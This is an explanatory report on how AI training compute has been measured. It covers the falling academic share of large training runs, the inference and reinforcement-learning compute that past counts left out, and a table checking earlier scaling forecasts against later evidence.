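In 2019 OpenAI warned that some AI research was becoming too expensive for academics. In 2022 Hernandez measured the academic share of large training runs for Ganguli and colleagues, using an expanded version of OpenAI's list of such runs. He classed each run as academic or industrial, mainly by the first author's employer, and fitted a smooth curve to the results. The academic share had fallen steeply over the decade.

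He counted authors with both kinds of employer as industrial because, in Anthropic's experience, such people prefer to use a company's computers. That choice exaggerates the decline if joint appointments became more common. But the data left out the models that companies used in search, recommendation and self-driving cars, so they may have understated industry's lead. Ganguli and colleagues warned readers to interpret the figures carefully.

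Epoch AI's list shows the same shift from universities to companies. In 2012 the University of Toronto's AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in training, not far below the year's largest entry, at 6.0 × 10^17. From January 2021 to June 2022 the largest model built by a university alone was Carnegie Mellon's PolyCoder, at 1.1 × 10^21. Google's PaLM used about 2,300 times as much. Companies led the development of all 21 models listed between January 2020 and June 2022 that used at least 10^23 FLOP.

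Universities have not caught up since, and the AI Index found no notable models from universities alone in 2024. These counts show who trains large models but are a poor measure of who has the important ideas. For example, Meta released the parameters of its Llama models, which let other researchers study systems they could not have afforded to train.

### What the measurements left out

OpenAI's 2018 count left out inference, although inference already accounted for most neural network compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute had gone to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs, which the 2018 count measured, made up less than a quarter of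 the company's compute.

The limits of training compute as a measure of progress matter more now that models can improve their answers by reasoning for longer. The first such models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Growth in training compute did not accelerate comparably over the same period, so tracking it alone would have missed the change.

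GPT-5 also broke the pattern of earlier releases, because OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for its predecessor. According to the AI publication Transformer, each previous GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the series.

The measurements treated reinforcement learning inconsistently. OpenAI's 2018 count included it, since AlphaGo Zero learned this way, but the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 covered only pre-training, the initial training on text and other data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress also covers only pre-training. According to one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, moving to reasoning models is as beneficial as using ten times the pre-training compute, but users pay for part of that benefit through higher inference costs.

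FLOP/s is also a less suitable unit for inference. A chip running a large model may spend much of its time moving data, so its FLOP/s can be a poor guide to how much useful work it does. The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists under November 2026, therefore also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### Claims and later evidence

The table separates what the researchers measured from what they or others predicted. It includes the claims about scaling laws and sudden abilities.

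| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2017 (OpenAI, 2018) | A larger dataset gave 3.7 months, but AlphaGo Zero's figure is now in doubt | Rapid growth well supported; the 300,000-fold total uncertain |
| The trend would continue for five years (Brockman, 2018) | Growth slowed around 2018 to about four- or fivefold a year | Wrong |
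| Compute would grow 570,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 (extrapolation; OpenAI made no such forecast) | Estimated growth of 130- to 32,000-fold | Wrong |
| Cost would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years (Carey, 2018) | The trend ended in time, but spending was still far below his ceiling | Right about the end; cause unproven |
| The trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already (Lohn and Musser, 2022) | It had already broken, and slower growth continued | Right |
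| Compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) | Estimates for other tasks range from about 5 to 11 months, with wide margins | Sound for its task; probably too slow for large language models |
| Loss falls predictably as compute grows (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately, but later work corrected the advice on model size | Largely right |
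| Academics' share of large training runs was falling (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) | Universities alone produced no notable models in 2024 | Right |
| Particular abilities can appear suddenly (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) | The choice of scoring explains some jumps but not all | Partly right |
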